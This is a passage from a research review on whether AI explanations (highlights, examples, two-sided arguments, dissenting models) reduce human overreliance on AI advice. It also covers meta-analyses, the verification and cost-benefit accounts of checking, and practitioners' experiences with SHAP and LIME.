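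Xuan and colleagues plan to test complementary pairs on people and compare them with plain disclaimers.

### Passages and explanations in fact-checking

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowd workers judged whether claims were true with help from retrieved passages, a language model's explanation of its verdict, or both. People with explanations worked faster than people with passages and were about as accurate overall, but they tended to follow the explanation even when it was wrong.

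To reduce overreliance, Si and colleagues had the model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. These two-sided explanations did reduce it, but people who read them did not do significantly better than people who read the passages. People who saw passages with an explanation also did no better than people who saw only the passages. The study split eighty people across several displays, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, a plausible reason for the result is that an explanation that summarizes the passages adds little when it is right and conflicts with them when it is wrong.

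*Show me the evidence* tests the same combination, but keeps the documents available to everyone and varies the explanation. Each of 208 people saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two documents that people could open in the same window. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group got reasons for the verdict, a second got reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents, and a third got only a sentence restating the verdict and percentage. For each claim, people chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

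| Explanation | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The researchers had predicted that explaining the uncertainty would reduce overreliance. Compared with reasons for the verdict, reasons for the uncertainty lowered acceptance of wrong verdicts by about 7 points, but they also lowered acceptance of right ones by about 5, which looks mostly like general caution. The type of explanation had no significant effect on acceptance (p = .164), and the effect did not depend on whether the verdict was right. The study had enough people to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small benefit.

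The uncertainty explanations were also hard to follow. The model classified the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build as false, with 31% certainty. Its explanation listed a headline debunking the claim as a reason for more certainty, then listed words from the same headline as a reason for less, because the headline repeats the claim to deny it. One participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

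Participants mainly used the documents. They said they based 67.8% of their decisions on them, compared with about 60% for the explanations in the two groups that had real ones (participants could name several sources). Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened a link in about a quarter of cases. Having the text in the same window probably helps, though the tasks also differed.

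In a trial run, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true or false, and people read the documents and ignored the model. The researchers then changed the question to direct attention to the model and added a five-minute limit, yet people still read the documents, which makes their reading more impressive. However, someone who chose "do more research" on a wrong verdict may just have been unsure, without having spotted the error.

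Explanations clearly replaced some reading, since the share of people who opened everything fell from 83% to under 60%. Even so, people did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. The paper attributes this to the documents and suggests that access to evidence keeps explanations from causing overreliance. That may be true, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them.

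The researchers removed source names from the documents to keep people's opinions of particular publishers out of the results. But some participants then judged credibility by whether a text contained statistics, which any unreliable source can include.

The trust results are harder to interpret. Across all participants, people who trusted the system more also followed it more (correlation 0.43), yet the paper reports a negative correlation between trust and reliance within each of the three groups. Both could be true only if the groups differed greatly in average trust and reliance. They did not, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or mislabelled. The paper also reports that people with more trust used the explanations more and the documents less, though both correlations were weak.

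### Arguments for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested two-sided explanations on people who had no documents to check. In its experiment with engineering exam questions, one of the five groups of 25 saw up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. They accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers. The figure was 54.2% for people who saw only the answer, 54.0% for those who saw the full reasoning text and 58.0% for those who saw a one-sided explanation. (These are the paper's direct counts, which differ by up to about a point from figures calculated from its accuracy scores.)

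As before, these figures do not support the paper's claim that reasoning text increased false trust. Compared with the answer alone, summaries of the reasoning led people to accept more right answers (66.0% versus 60.4%) and fewer wrong ones (51.0% versus 54.2%), although the paper describes two-sided explanations as the only format that did both. Two-sided explanations and full reasoning text had the same overall accuracy, 60.4%.

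The paper gives no significance tests for these comparisons. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 46.9% and 54.2% comes from about seven judgments. If the two displays worked equally well, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. That estimate is probably too low, because it treats the four judgments each person made about wrong answers as independent. The 11-point gap between two-sided and one-sided explanations is larger, but chance would produce one that size about one time in nine.

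Two-sided explanations require the model to write objections to every answer, including the right ones, so it isn't obvious why they should work. For one calculus problem that the system had solved correctly, the case against the answer only listed mistakes someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step. Such objections help a reader only if they are more convincing when the answer is wrong. The results hint that they were, since acceptance fell by 11 points for wrong answers and 6 points for right ones, compared with one-sided explanations.

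Two-sided explanations showed no benefit over the full reasoning text on problems that people said they could not solve, where they most needed help. People judged 56.7% of these answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 58.9% with the reasoning text. Of the answers they accepted, 45.9% were wrong with two-sided explanations and 43.9% with the reasoning text. These subgroups are even smaller, so the results don't establish that reasoning text is better, but they don't support the paper's recommendation of two-sided explanations for lay users either.

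### A second model that disagrees

*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested whether people are less likely to follow a wrong label when they also see a different model's explanation for the opposite answer. The different model may really have reached that answer, whereas a model prompted to object to its own answer has to make up the objections.

They returned to the fake hotel reviews of Lai and Tan and the same simple classifier, which is right about 87% of the time. They also trained a small neural network on the same reviews. The two models disagreed on 32 of the test reviews, and the researchers chose 20 of these, on which the original classifier was right 12 times and wrong eight times. The 178 participants all saw the same 20 reviews and the classifier's labels. They were divided into four groups:

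- labels only
- labels with LIME highlights supporting them
- the same, plus the neural network's opposite label and the highlights supporting that
- labels with highlights for and against, all from the original classifier

People who saw the second model's dissent accepted significantly fewer wrong labels than people who saw only supporting highlights (p < 0.001) or people who saw highlights for and against from one model (p = 0.009). Extra colours alone were therefore not enough to produce the effect. Reingold and colleagues had also expected supporting highlights to make people accept more wrong labels than no explanation would, but this did not happen.

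Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues take this as a good sign, reasoning that accuracy would have dropped if people had merely become more suspicious. But constant accuracy is what one would expect if people accepted fewer of the first model's labels without getting better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones, since better judgement would have raised accuracy. Suppose the dissent lowers acceptance of wrong labels by 15 percentage points. With eight wrong labels, each person gains 1.2 correct judgments on average. If overall accuracy stays the same, they must lose 1.2 on the 12 right labels, which means their rejection rate for those labels rises by 10 percentage points.

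The experiment also can't separate the effect of the second explanation from that of the opposite label, because no group saw that label without highlights. Learning that another model disagrees is a reason for doubt even without an explanation. Some participants said they chose whichever label had more highlighted words, which isn't what the highlights were for.

Two models trained on the same data seldom disagree, so Reingold and colleagues looked for ways to create more disagreement. Their results suggest that disagreement becomes less useful as it becomes more common. A second network trained in the usual way disagreed with the classifier on about 9% of the 320 test reviews, or 28 reviews, and was right on roughly 15 of them. When they trained a network to disagree more often, it disagreed on about 17%, or 53 reviews, but was right on only about 14, so almost all of the extra disagreements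 were false alarms.

They also found ways to produce a dissenting model for almost any single review. One way was to add the review, with the opposite label, to a small training set. With 320 training reviews, this flipped the prediction 91% of the time, and the resulting model was still right on 84% of the test set. Such a model can supply an argument for the other side, but it doesn't show that the original label is wrong, because nearly every review can be given one.

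### Highlights and examples together

Examples helped people more than highlights did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, so combining the two seems promising. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) tested the combination in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, though with photographs of birds rather than text. Each of the 274 participants named the bird, saw the system's answer with or without an explanation, and could then change their own answer. The system was right on seven of the 12 photographs. The highlights marked the parts of the photograph that most influenced the system's answer. The examples were the two training photographs that the system treated as most similar, and the combined version showed those two photographs with highlights.

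| Explanation | Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | Right first answers kept despite wrong advice | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

Casolin and colleagues found no significant difference between showing highlights with examples and showing examples alone, and no explanation led to better final answers than the system's advice by itself. People who saw examples, with or without highlights, were more likely to take right advice than people who saw only highlights. But they were also more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one than people who saw no explanation. The researchers chose these comparisons after collecting the data, so the results need confirmation.

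This result probably differs from Chen and colleagues' because their examples had labels, which let people see the system failing on similar cases. Casolin and colleagues left out both the true labels and the system's predictions so that the highlights and the examples would give about the same amount of information. Without labels, two similar-looking birds can only make the system's answer look reasonable.

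The combined display also repeated information by design, so it scores badly on Xuan and colleagues' criteria of novelty and non-redundancy. Its failure is evidence against presenting the same information twice, but it doesn't show that pairing different explanations fails.

In the second part of the experiment, people predicted the system's answer from an explanation alone. When the system was wrong and both examples matched its answer, people predicted that answer about 34 percentage points more often with examples than with highlights. In the first part, however, examples had not made people better at rejecting the system's mistakes. Casolin and colleagues doubt that the prediction task measures understanding, because people can guess what the system will answer without knowing why.

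### Warning people about the model

A designer can tell people in advance where the system fails, instead of adding another explanation. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom. The system judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, so the results may not carry over to text. For each of 15 photographs, everyone saw a melanoma score, a reliability score that was low when the photograph was unlike the training data, and a highlighted picture.

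The groups differed only in their introduction. The first saw no examples, the second saw only confident predictions, the third saw only unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction even though the skin was the same.

People who got the warning rated their trust in individual predictions about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who got no examples, and their estimates of the system's accuracy were higher by about the same amount. Their answers to a general trust questionnaire did not differ significantly once Ventura and colleagues accounted for differences such as a general tendency to trust AI. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the warning, and that difference was not significant. Candour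 may make a system seem more trustworthy, but the higher ratings may also come from a fuller introduction instead of from the warning.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and benchmarks such as the system's accuracy on the set of photographs that person saw, which was one of five. For trust in individual predictions, the set explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, while the introduction added only about 3%. They conclude that experience with particular cases matters more than what people hear beforehand. But much of that contrast comes from the calculation, because most of the benchmarks differ from set to set and the distance would therefore vary even if everyone gave the same rating. The gap is much smaller in the raw ratings, where the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction added 5.4%.

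Calibration didn't improve over the 15 photographs either, which is unsurprising because nobody told participants which predictions were right. Participants also weren't asked to decide whether to follow the system, so the study didn't measure reliance. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were so closely correlated (0.87 to 0.93) that all three may have measured the same thing.

### The costs of adding more

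Extra explanations take time to read, but there is little experimental data on how much. The clearest evidence is from Si and colleagues, whose participants checked claims faster with explanations than with passages. Showing both adds back the reading that the explanation was supposed to save, with no measurable gain. Two-sided explanations can be twice as long as one-sided ones. A designer might accept the extra reading for a medical or legal question but not for a trivia question. None of these studies compares the extra time with the errors avoided.

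Overload is a common explanation for disappointing results. Casolin and colleagues suggest that people had too much to look at in the combined display, and Xuan and colleagues warn that complicated pairs could have the same effect, but neither paper measured overload. People can also skip some of the extra material, as many did with the documents in *Show me the evidence*. Skipping redundant material is harmless, but it is a problem if a fluent summary leads people to skip the only page that contradicts it.

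Feeling that they understand an explanation can make this worse for people. In the exam-question experiment, people said whether each explanation had helped them see how the system reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the reasoning texts, although a separate model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards. When people found a reasoning text helpful, they judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they found it unhelpful, those figures were 35.6% and 66.7%.

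Agreement between explanations can also be falsely reassuring. A highlight and a counterfactual for the same prediction both describe the same classifier, so when they match, the reader learns more about the classifier but gains no new evidence that its label is right. Agreement between two separate models is better evidence, but only somewhat. In the hotel review data, when the original classifier and the ordinarily trained second network agreed, their label was right about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for the classifier alone. The classifier made 38 mistakes on the 320 test reviews, and the second network repeated about 23 of them, so a reader who took agreement as proof would have accepted most of the classifier's mistakes.

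## Pooled results and theories of when explanations help

Many of the experiments above were too small to show much on their own, and some had opposite results. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments. One experiment may score people on fake reviews and another on X-rays, so researchers first put every result on a common scale. They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 is a gain of one point. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

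### The average effect of adding an explanation

The most direct test of whether explanations help compares people who see a system's advice and an explanation with people who see only the advice. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes 11 such comparisons, from the nine articles with usable results among the 393 it started with. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) includes 68 comparisons from 27 usable articles.

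Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether a person working with a system does better than the better of the two alone. Overall, people with a system did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23).

| Analysis | What it compares | Results | Average effect (95% interval) |
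|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Advice with and without an explanation | 11 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | Advice with and without an explanation | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, explanation shown | Person and system against the better of the two | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, no explanation | Person and system against the better of the two | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

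The last two rows come largely from different experiments with different tasks, so the small gap between them is weak evidence about explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues still suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations, which is a strong conclusion to draw from an indirect comparison.

Even the small benefit Haag found may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants dropped from the analysis. The average effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance (p = .49).

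Little of this evidence concerns text. Only 96 of the 370 results in the 2024 analysis come from tasks with text alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues don't report the effect of explanations within that group. Three of the 11 comparisons in the 2022 analysis concern text, with effects of −0.09, −0.02 and 0.01. All three come from one article about spotting toxic online comments. People in that experiment scored about 52% with the system's advice and 54% without it, so there was little useful advice to explain. Haag didn't analyse text separately.

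The 2022 analysis also reports a much larger figure for text, 0.72. It compares people who had advice and explanations with people who had no help, so it includes the benefit of the advice as well as any benefit of the explanations. More than half of the 23 results behind it come from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations added no significant benefit beyond the machine's answer and confidence. Schemmer and colleagues also counted a confidence figure as an explanation, whereas Haag counted it as part of the plain advice.

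Explanations may help people more when the system is generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find, read and pool 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 results. People improved more over working alone in experiments where the system gave an explanation (p = .002). In the 2024 analysis, the improvement had been almost the same with explanations (0.62) and without them (0.65). The researchers call the newer finding exploratory. It again compares different experiments, and it is one of many comparisons they ran without correcting for the number of tests.

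### How help and harm can cancel out

An average near zero could mean that explanations rarely matter, or that they help in some experiments and hurt in others. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Haag found that a few unusual results caused much of the spread. Removing five of the 68 estimates cut the share of variation that chance could not explain from 50% to 15%, while the average stayed at about 0.1. Discarding extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, but such a large drop suggests big effects on overall accuracy are uncommon.

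An explanation's benefits and harms can also cancel out within one experiment. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 6 percentage points more of the system's right answers and 14 points more of its wrong ones. The effect on their accuracy then depends on how often the system is right.

| System's accuracy | Gain from right answers | Loss from wrong answers | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
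| 90% | 5.4 points | 1.4 points | +4.0 |
| 70% | 4.2 points | 4.2 points | 0 |
| 50% | 3.0 points | 7.0 points | −4.0 |

People behave the same way in all three rows, yet a researcher who measured only accuracy would report a benefit in one, no effect in another and a harm in the third. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with highlighted images, found that the system's accuracy strongly affected the results, while features of the explanation had surprisingly little effect.

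Feedback may be another reason for the spread. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions with feedback, in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the system together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31), whereas with both explanations and feedback they tended to do better (0.30), although the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

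Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback teaches people when to believe an explanation. But none of the experiments varied feedback, and only 24 results combined it with explanations. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback in their experiments and found gains about as large without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused the gains. Berger and colleagues also say they used the original analysis's coding, but they count 172 results with explanations instead of 142.

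### Whether the reader can verify the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed an account of these mixed results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the system's answer. Describing how the system reached the answer is not enough. If a program picks the exit that leads out of a maze and draws the path, anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall. A list of the features the program used to choose the exit could be perfectly accurate, but the person would still have to solve the maze to check the answer.

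Fok and Weld think that for most decisions, no explanation makes the answer this easy to verify. For example, no explanation can prove that a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome isn't known yet.

The account fits the contrast between Wikipedia passages, which helped people reject wrong answers, and highlights on beer reviews, which did not. It also fits *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), in which factory workers inspected products and radiologists examined chest X-rays. Both groups did better with a heatmap and a score than with the score alone. The heatmap showed them where to look, and they had the training to judge what they saw.

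A reader's own skill can therefore matter as much as the explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface for two tasks, with a system that was right 73% of the time on both. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the system, still below the system's 73%. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the system. People who are good at a task are probably also better at spotting bad advice about it.

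However, a skilled reader may learn nothing new from an explanation they can verify. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments with text. Explanations improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive but did little for their judgements of sentiment, where the explanations contained almost no information that people lacked. As in Lai and Tan's experiment, the improvement in detecting deception may have come only from people accepting more of the system's answers.

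### Whether checking is worth the effort

People may also choose not to check an answer even when they could. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. On this view, overreliance is partly a choice, not just a bias or a habit.

Suppose a right decision earns 10 cents and the system is right 80% of the time. A person who accepts every answer earns 8 cents per question on average. Checking would catch every mistake and earn the full 10 cents, but if the effort feels like a cost of 3 cents, only 7 are left, so the person does better by accepting without checking. An explanation that cuts the cost of the effort to 1 cent leaves 9 cents, so checking becomes worthwhile. An explanation that cuts it to 2.5 cents leaves 7.5, so the person still doesn't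 check. An experimenter would find that this second explanation had no effect on overreliance, even though it made checking easier.

If some mistakes escape the check, and if checking never makes a person reject a right answer, then it pays when

(1 − p) × q × B > c.

Here p is the chance that the system is right, q is the share of its mistakes that the check reveals, B is the value of a right decision, and c is the effort of checking. Fok and Weld's account mainly concerns q, and the cost-benefit account adds B and c. If the 1-cent check reveals only 40% of the mistakes, it gains 0.2 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.8 cents and is no longer worth doing.

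Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance, as one would expect if people could easily check the answer without them. On hard mazes, explanations reduced it. Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to use, and it fell when a right answer paid more. The last experiment valued different explanations by measuring how much pay people would give up to avoid effort.

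This is good evidence that effort and rewards affect checking, because the researchers changed them directly. But a path through a maze is unusually easy to verify, and few explanations of text are as conclusive.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A designer can also make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people who made decisions about food. In one version, people decided first, then saw the system's advice and could change their minds. In another, they had to ask for the advice, and in the third, they had to wait for it.

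Together, these versions reduced overreliance compared with ordinary displays of advice and explanations. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chose its interface by user preference might therefore choose the one that leads users to accept more wrong answers.

The three versions also helped people with a high "need for cognition" more, on average. Psychologists use this term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, which they measure with a short questionnaire. So the people least inclined to check an answer on their own got less out of the designs meant to make them check.

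Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory differs from that of Buçinca and colleagues, who think people seldom analyse each piece of advice and instead follow a general rule about when to trust the system. But the results from Buçinca and colleagues also fit the cost-benefit account. Someone who has already worked out an answer has done most of the work of checking, and comparing it with the system's answer takes little more effort. The low ratings also make sense if people dislike the extra work.

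### Readers who enjoy effortful thinking

If checking takes less effort for people who enjoy it, they should be harder to mislead whatever explanation they see. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed decisions by 242 people about loan and job applications and found a more complicated pattern. Some people saw a local explanation, which showed how each detail about the applicant had affected the prediction. Others saw a "model-centric" explanation, which gave rules or a summary of the system's general behaviour.

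When the system was right, local explanations led to better decisions. In the fitted model, accuracy rose from about 49% to 59% when the system reported low confidence, and from 73% to 81% when it reported high confidence. Reported confidence therefore made a bigger difference than the type of explanation.

When the system was wrong and reported low confidence, people with a low need for cognition copied its answer less often if they saw local explanations rather than model-centric ones. The opposite was true of people with a high need for cognition. Cau and Spano suggest that analytical readers engage more with the details and persuade themselves that the system's answer is right.

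This reversal needs confirmation before anyone designs different displays for different personalities. It comes from only 133 decisions and is only just statistically significant (p = .041). The paper reports copying rates between 11% and 28%, but its regression table implies 62% to 81% for the job applications. The loan task is also a poor test of local against global explanations, because its "model-centric" group saw Anchor rules, which explain one prediction at a time.

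### Results that fit and results that don't

The table applies the two accounts to these findings and to some from earlier sections.

| Result | Verification | Cost and benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Passages exposed wrong answers, but highlights on beer reviews did not | Predicted | Predicted if passages made checking cheaper |
| Long passages helped less when people had to listen to them | Not predicted | Predicted |
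| Higher pay reduced overreliance on mazes | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Highlights led people to accept more wrong labels on beer reviews | Not predicted | Predicted only with an extra assumption |
| Most people accepted wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves | Not predicted | Predicted only if noticing took too much effort |
| Local explanations misled people who enjoy effortful thinking | Not predicted | Not predicted |

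The beer review results are a problem for the verification account because, on that account, an explanation that can't be verified should be useless, not harmful. The cost-benefit account can explain the harm if a convincing explanation makes the system seem more accurate. The person then assumes a higher p in the formula and expects to gain less from checking.

That flexibility also makes the account hard to refute, because a researcher who finds no benefit can always say afterwards that checking must have taken too much effort. To test the account on text, researchers would need to measure the effort of checking separately, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with mazes, and use that measure to predict which explanations people will use.

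## Interviews, surveys and usage records from practice

The experiments above mostly gave people a ready-made explanation and a set task. Practitioners also have to choose the explanation method, decide what to look for and often persuade a colleague of what they found. Most evidence on how they do this comes from tabular data, such as loan applications, and only a little comes from text.

### Faults that data scientists missed

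Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could find everyday faults using explanation tools. They interviewed six data scientists about problems at work, then built those problems into a task and watched 11 people attempt it. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six participants used a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so its workings can be shown directly. The other five used SHAP charts of a more complicated model.

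The researchers asked a question about each problem, such as how age relates to income. They gave credit for any answer that expressed confusion, suspicion or a wish for more testing.

| Problem | How it entered the task | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 10% of high earners got the average age, 38, in place of their own | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
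| Redundant features | Education appeared twice, as a label and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours became four bands: 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Change over time | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | A question asked for improvements based on 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

The first four rows are the real test of the tools, because people can doubt that a model from 1994 still works, or that 20 errors are enough to go on, with little help from a chart. In those four rows, participants succeeded 11 times out of 44, even with a question pointing them to the right feature. Their average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

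The false ages produced a spike at 38, which several people saw and explained away. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average incomes in the data, found that they agreed with SHAP about age, and gave the highest confidence rating. The chart was accurate about the model, which had learned that 38-year-olds earn more. Checking the chart against the same faulty data could only confirm that the model had learned the fault. Some participants also trusted SHAP because so many people use it. Two others lost faith in the tools, one of them after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its values.

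Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The rearranged charts lowered people's confidence in the model but had no significant effect on their confidence in the explanations, on how many people voiced suspicions or on how ready they thought the model was for use. One person who saw rearranged charts wrote that a college education, a full-time job, a civilian spouse and being white indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense".

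About two thirds of the survey participants leaned towards deploying the model. The charts may not be the reason, because the model was about 90% accurate on test data and no group rated it without the charts. The evidence that people misread the charts is more direct. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores meant in a chart of a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand the scores at all. People with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

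*Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) found much the same gap between impressions and results as *Interpreting Interpretability* had in 2020. Participants in the later study had a good overall impression of SHAP and LIME as aids to finding faults, but only two found a deliberately added fault with SHAP, and only one with LIME.

### Choosing between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said they almost always run more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All 25 already used such methods in their jobs, so the figures don't show how common this disagreement is among practitioners in general.

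One data scientist described two explanations of a refused loan. In the first, a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the second it counted against refusal. The data scientist would trust the prediction if given the first explanation but not if given the second. Both explained the same prediction from the same model, so this person's trust depended on which explanation program was used.

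In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for a model that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. When the two explanations disagreed, participants said which they would rely on and why. About a third of their reasons were about the method's theory or how new it was, and another third were about which explanation better matched their intuition. In a further 23%, participants said only that LIME and SHAP are the right methods for tabular data. When KernelSHAP disagreed with another method, participants chose it two thirds of the time. They chose Gradient × Input in only 7% of its disagreements with other methods.

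Choosing explanations by intuition favours plausible ones over faithful ones. In the newsgroup example, a practitioner who preferred the more sensible-looking highlights would have discarded the ones that revealed the classifier's use of message headers. But intuition can also lead people to useful questions. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and suspected that the training data were biased.

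The best-known figure from this study is that 86% of responses showed practitioners using arbitrary rules or not knowing how to resolve disagreements. It comes from the 14 people who said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two would measure how faithful each explanation was. "Arbitrary" is a little unfair to the seven, since some of their rules considered how well founded a method was. That can be a good reason to choose a method if it answers the practitioner's question.

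A newer survey suggests that habits have not changed much. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method. Eighteen said it was easy to use or well documented, 16 that it was popular, and only ten that rigorous research supported it. Eight had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which is a reasonable way to look for faults in a model but measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

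### Practitioners who distrust the tools

Other practitioners trust explanations too little to use them. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 42 people about problems in software that uses machine learning. Three distrusted explanation tools because the output did not always make sense. One had seen Shapley values with the wrong sign and said the tool "produces more questions than answers". Four others found it hard to explain predictions to customers or managers, who could not interpret the charts. Only one of the 42 reported using explanations in a finished product to increase trust.

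Côté and colleagues later excluded six of the interviews, three of them because the person had never worked on such a system, so one in 36 would be fairer than that last figure. They also asked broad questions about data, testing and maintenance, so someone who used explanations without trouble may never have mentioned them. Still, in a follow-up questionnaire answered by 21 practitioners, nonsensical explanations and the difficulty of explaining predictions to non-experts were among the more frequent problems.

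Data scientists trusted the tools too much in Kaur and colleagues' study and too little in Côté and colleagues'. This may be because Kaur and colleagues gave people an unfamiliar dataset and a tool that someone else had set up, while Côté and colleagues heard from people who had tried to explain their own models. Experience probably makes practitioners more sceptical, as it did in Kaur and colleagues' survey. But sceptics can misjudge explanations too. A Shapley value with the "wrong" sign might accurately reflect something odd that the model has learned, and a practitioner who blames the tool will miss it.

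Practitioners who work with text seem no happier with explanation methods. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who explain language systems, most of them in industry. The interviewees mainly wanted explanations to be faithful and simple, and 73% were dissatisfied with the methods they had. By contrast, 26 of the 34 people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues said explanations had helped moderately or significantly, though 15 of the 34 did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

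Both samples are small, and people who like explanations may be more willing to answer a survey about them. The questions also differed, since a method can help with one project and still fall short of what its user wants. Neither figure measures whether the explanations were right, and Kaur and colleagues' participants also felt that they understood their charts.

There is even less evidence from practice about explanations that language models write. *ExCritique* (2026), which presents a tool for evaluating such explanations in bulk, began with interviews of nine practitioners and researchers. Three had never had to judge the quality of an explanation and drew on their experience with translations or summaries instead.

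### Explanation as shared work

In most of these studies, one person looks at one chart. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 people at 20 companies, who described something more like a series of meetings. Model builders design and test the system. Model breakers, such as doctors, product managers and auditors, know enough about the subject or the law to find faults in the system. Model consumers use the results. One person can have more than one of these roles.

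Work on explanations starts before a model exists. In banks, model builders ask business analysts which features make sense for judging credit, and some write a document with the auditors to justify each feature. Later, the builders show the breakers test cases and lists of important features, and revise the model after hearing the breakers' objections. A doctor who builds hospital models described having feedback meetings about every three weeks.

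People in different roles also want different things from an explanation. Doctors wanted to know what they could change about a patient's condition, and a list of 200 ranked features did not help them. Bank staff wanted to know how a refused loan could become an approved one, which a counterfactual explanation can answer. One team built its model so that a higher grade average or law school admission score could never lower the result, and told users so. This guarantee covers every applicant, while a highlight or example cannot.

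Many of the builders had tried LIME and SHAP and felt uneasy about them. One called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed from run to run, and found SHAP more consistent but still only an estimate.

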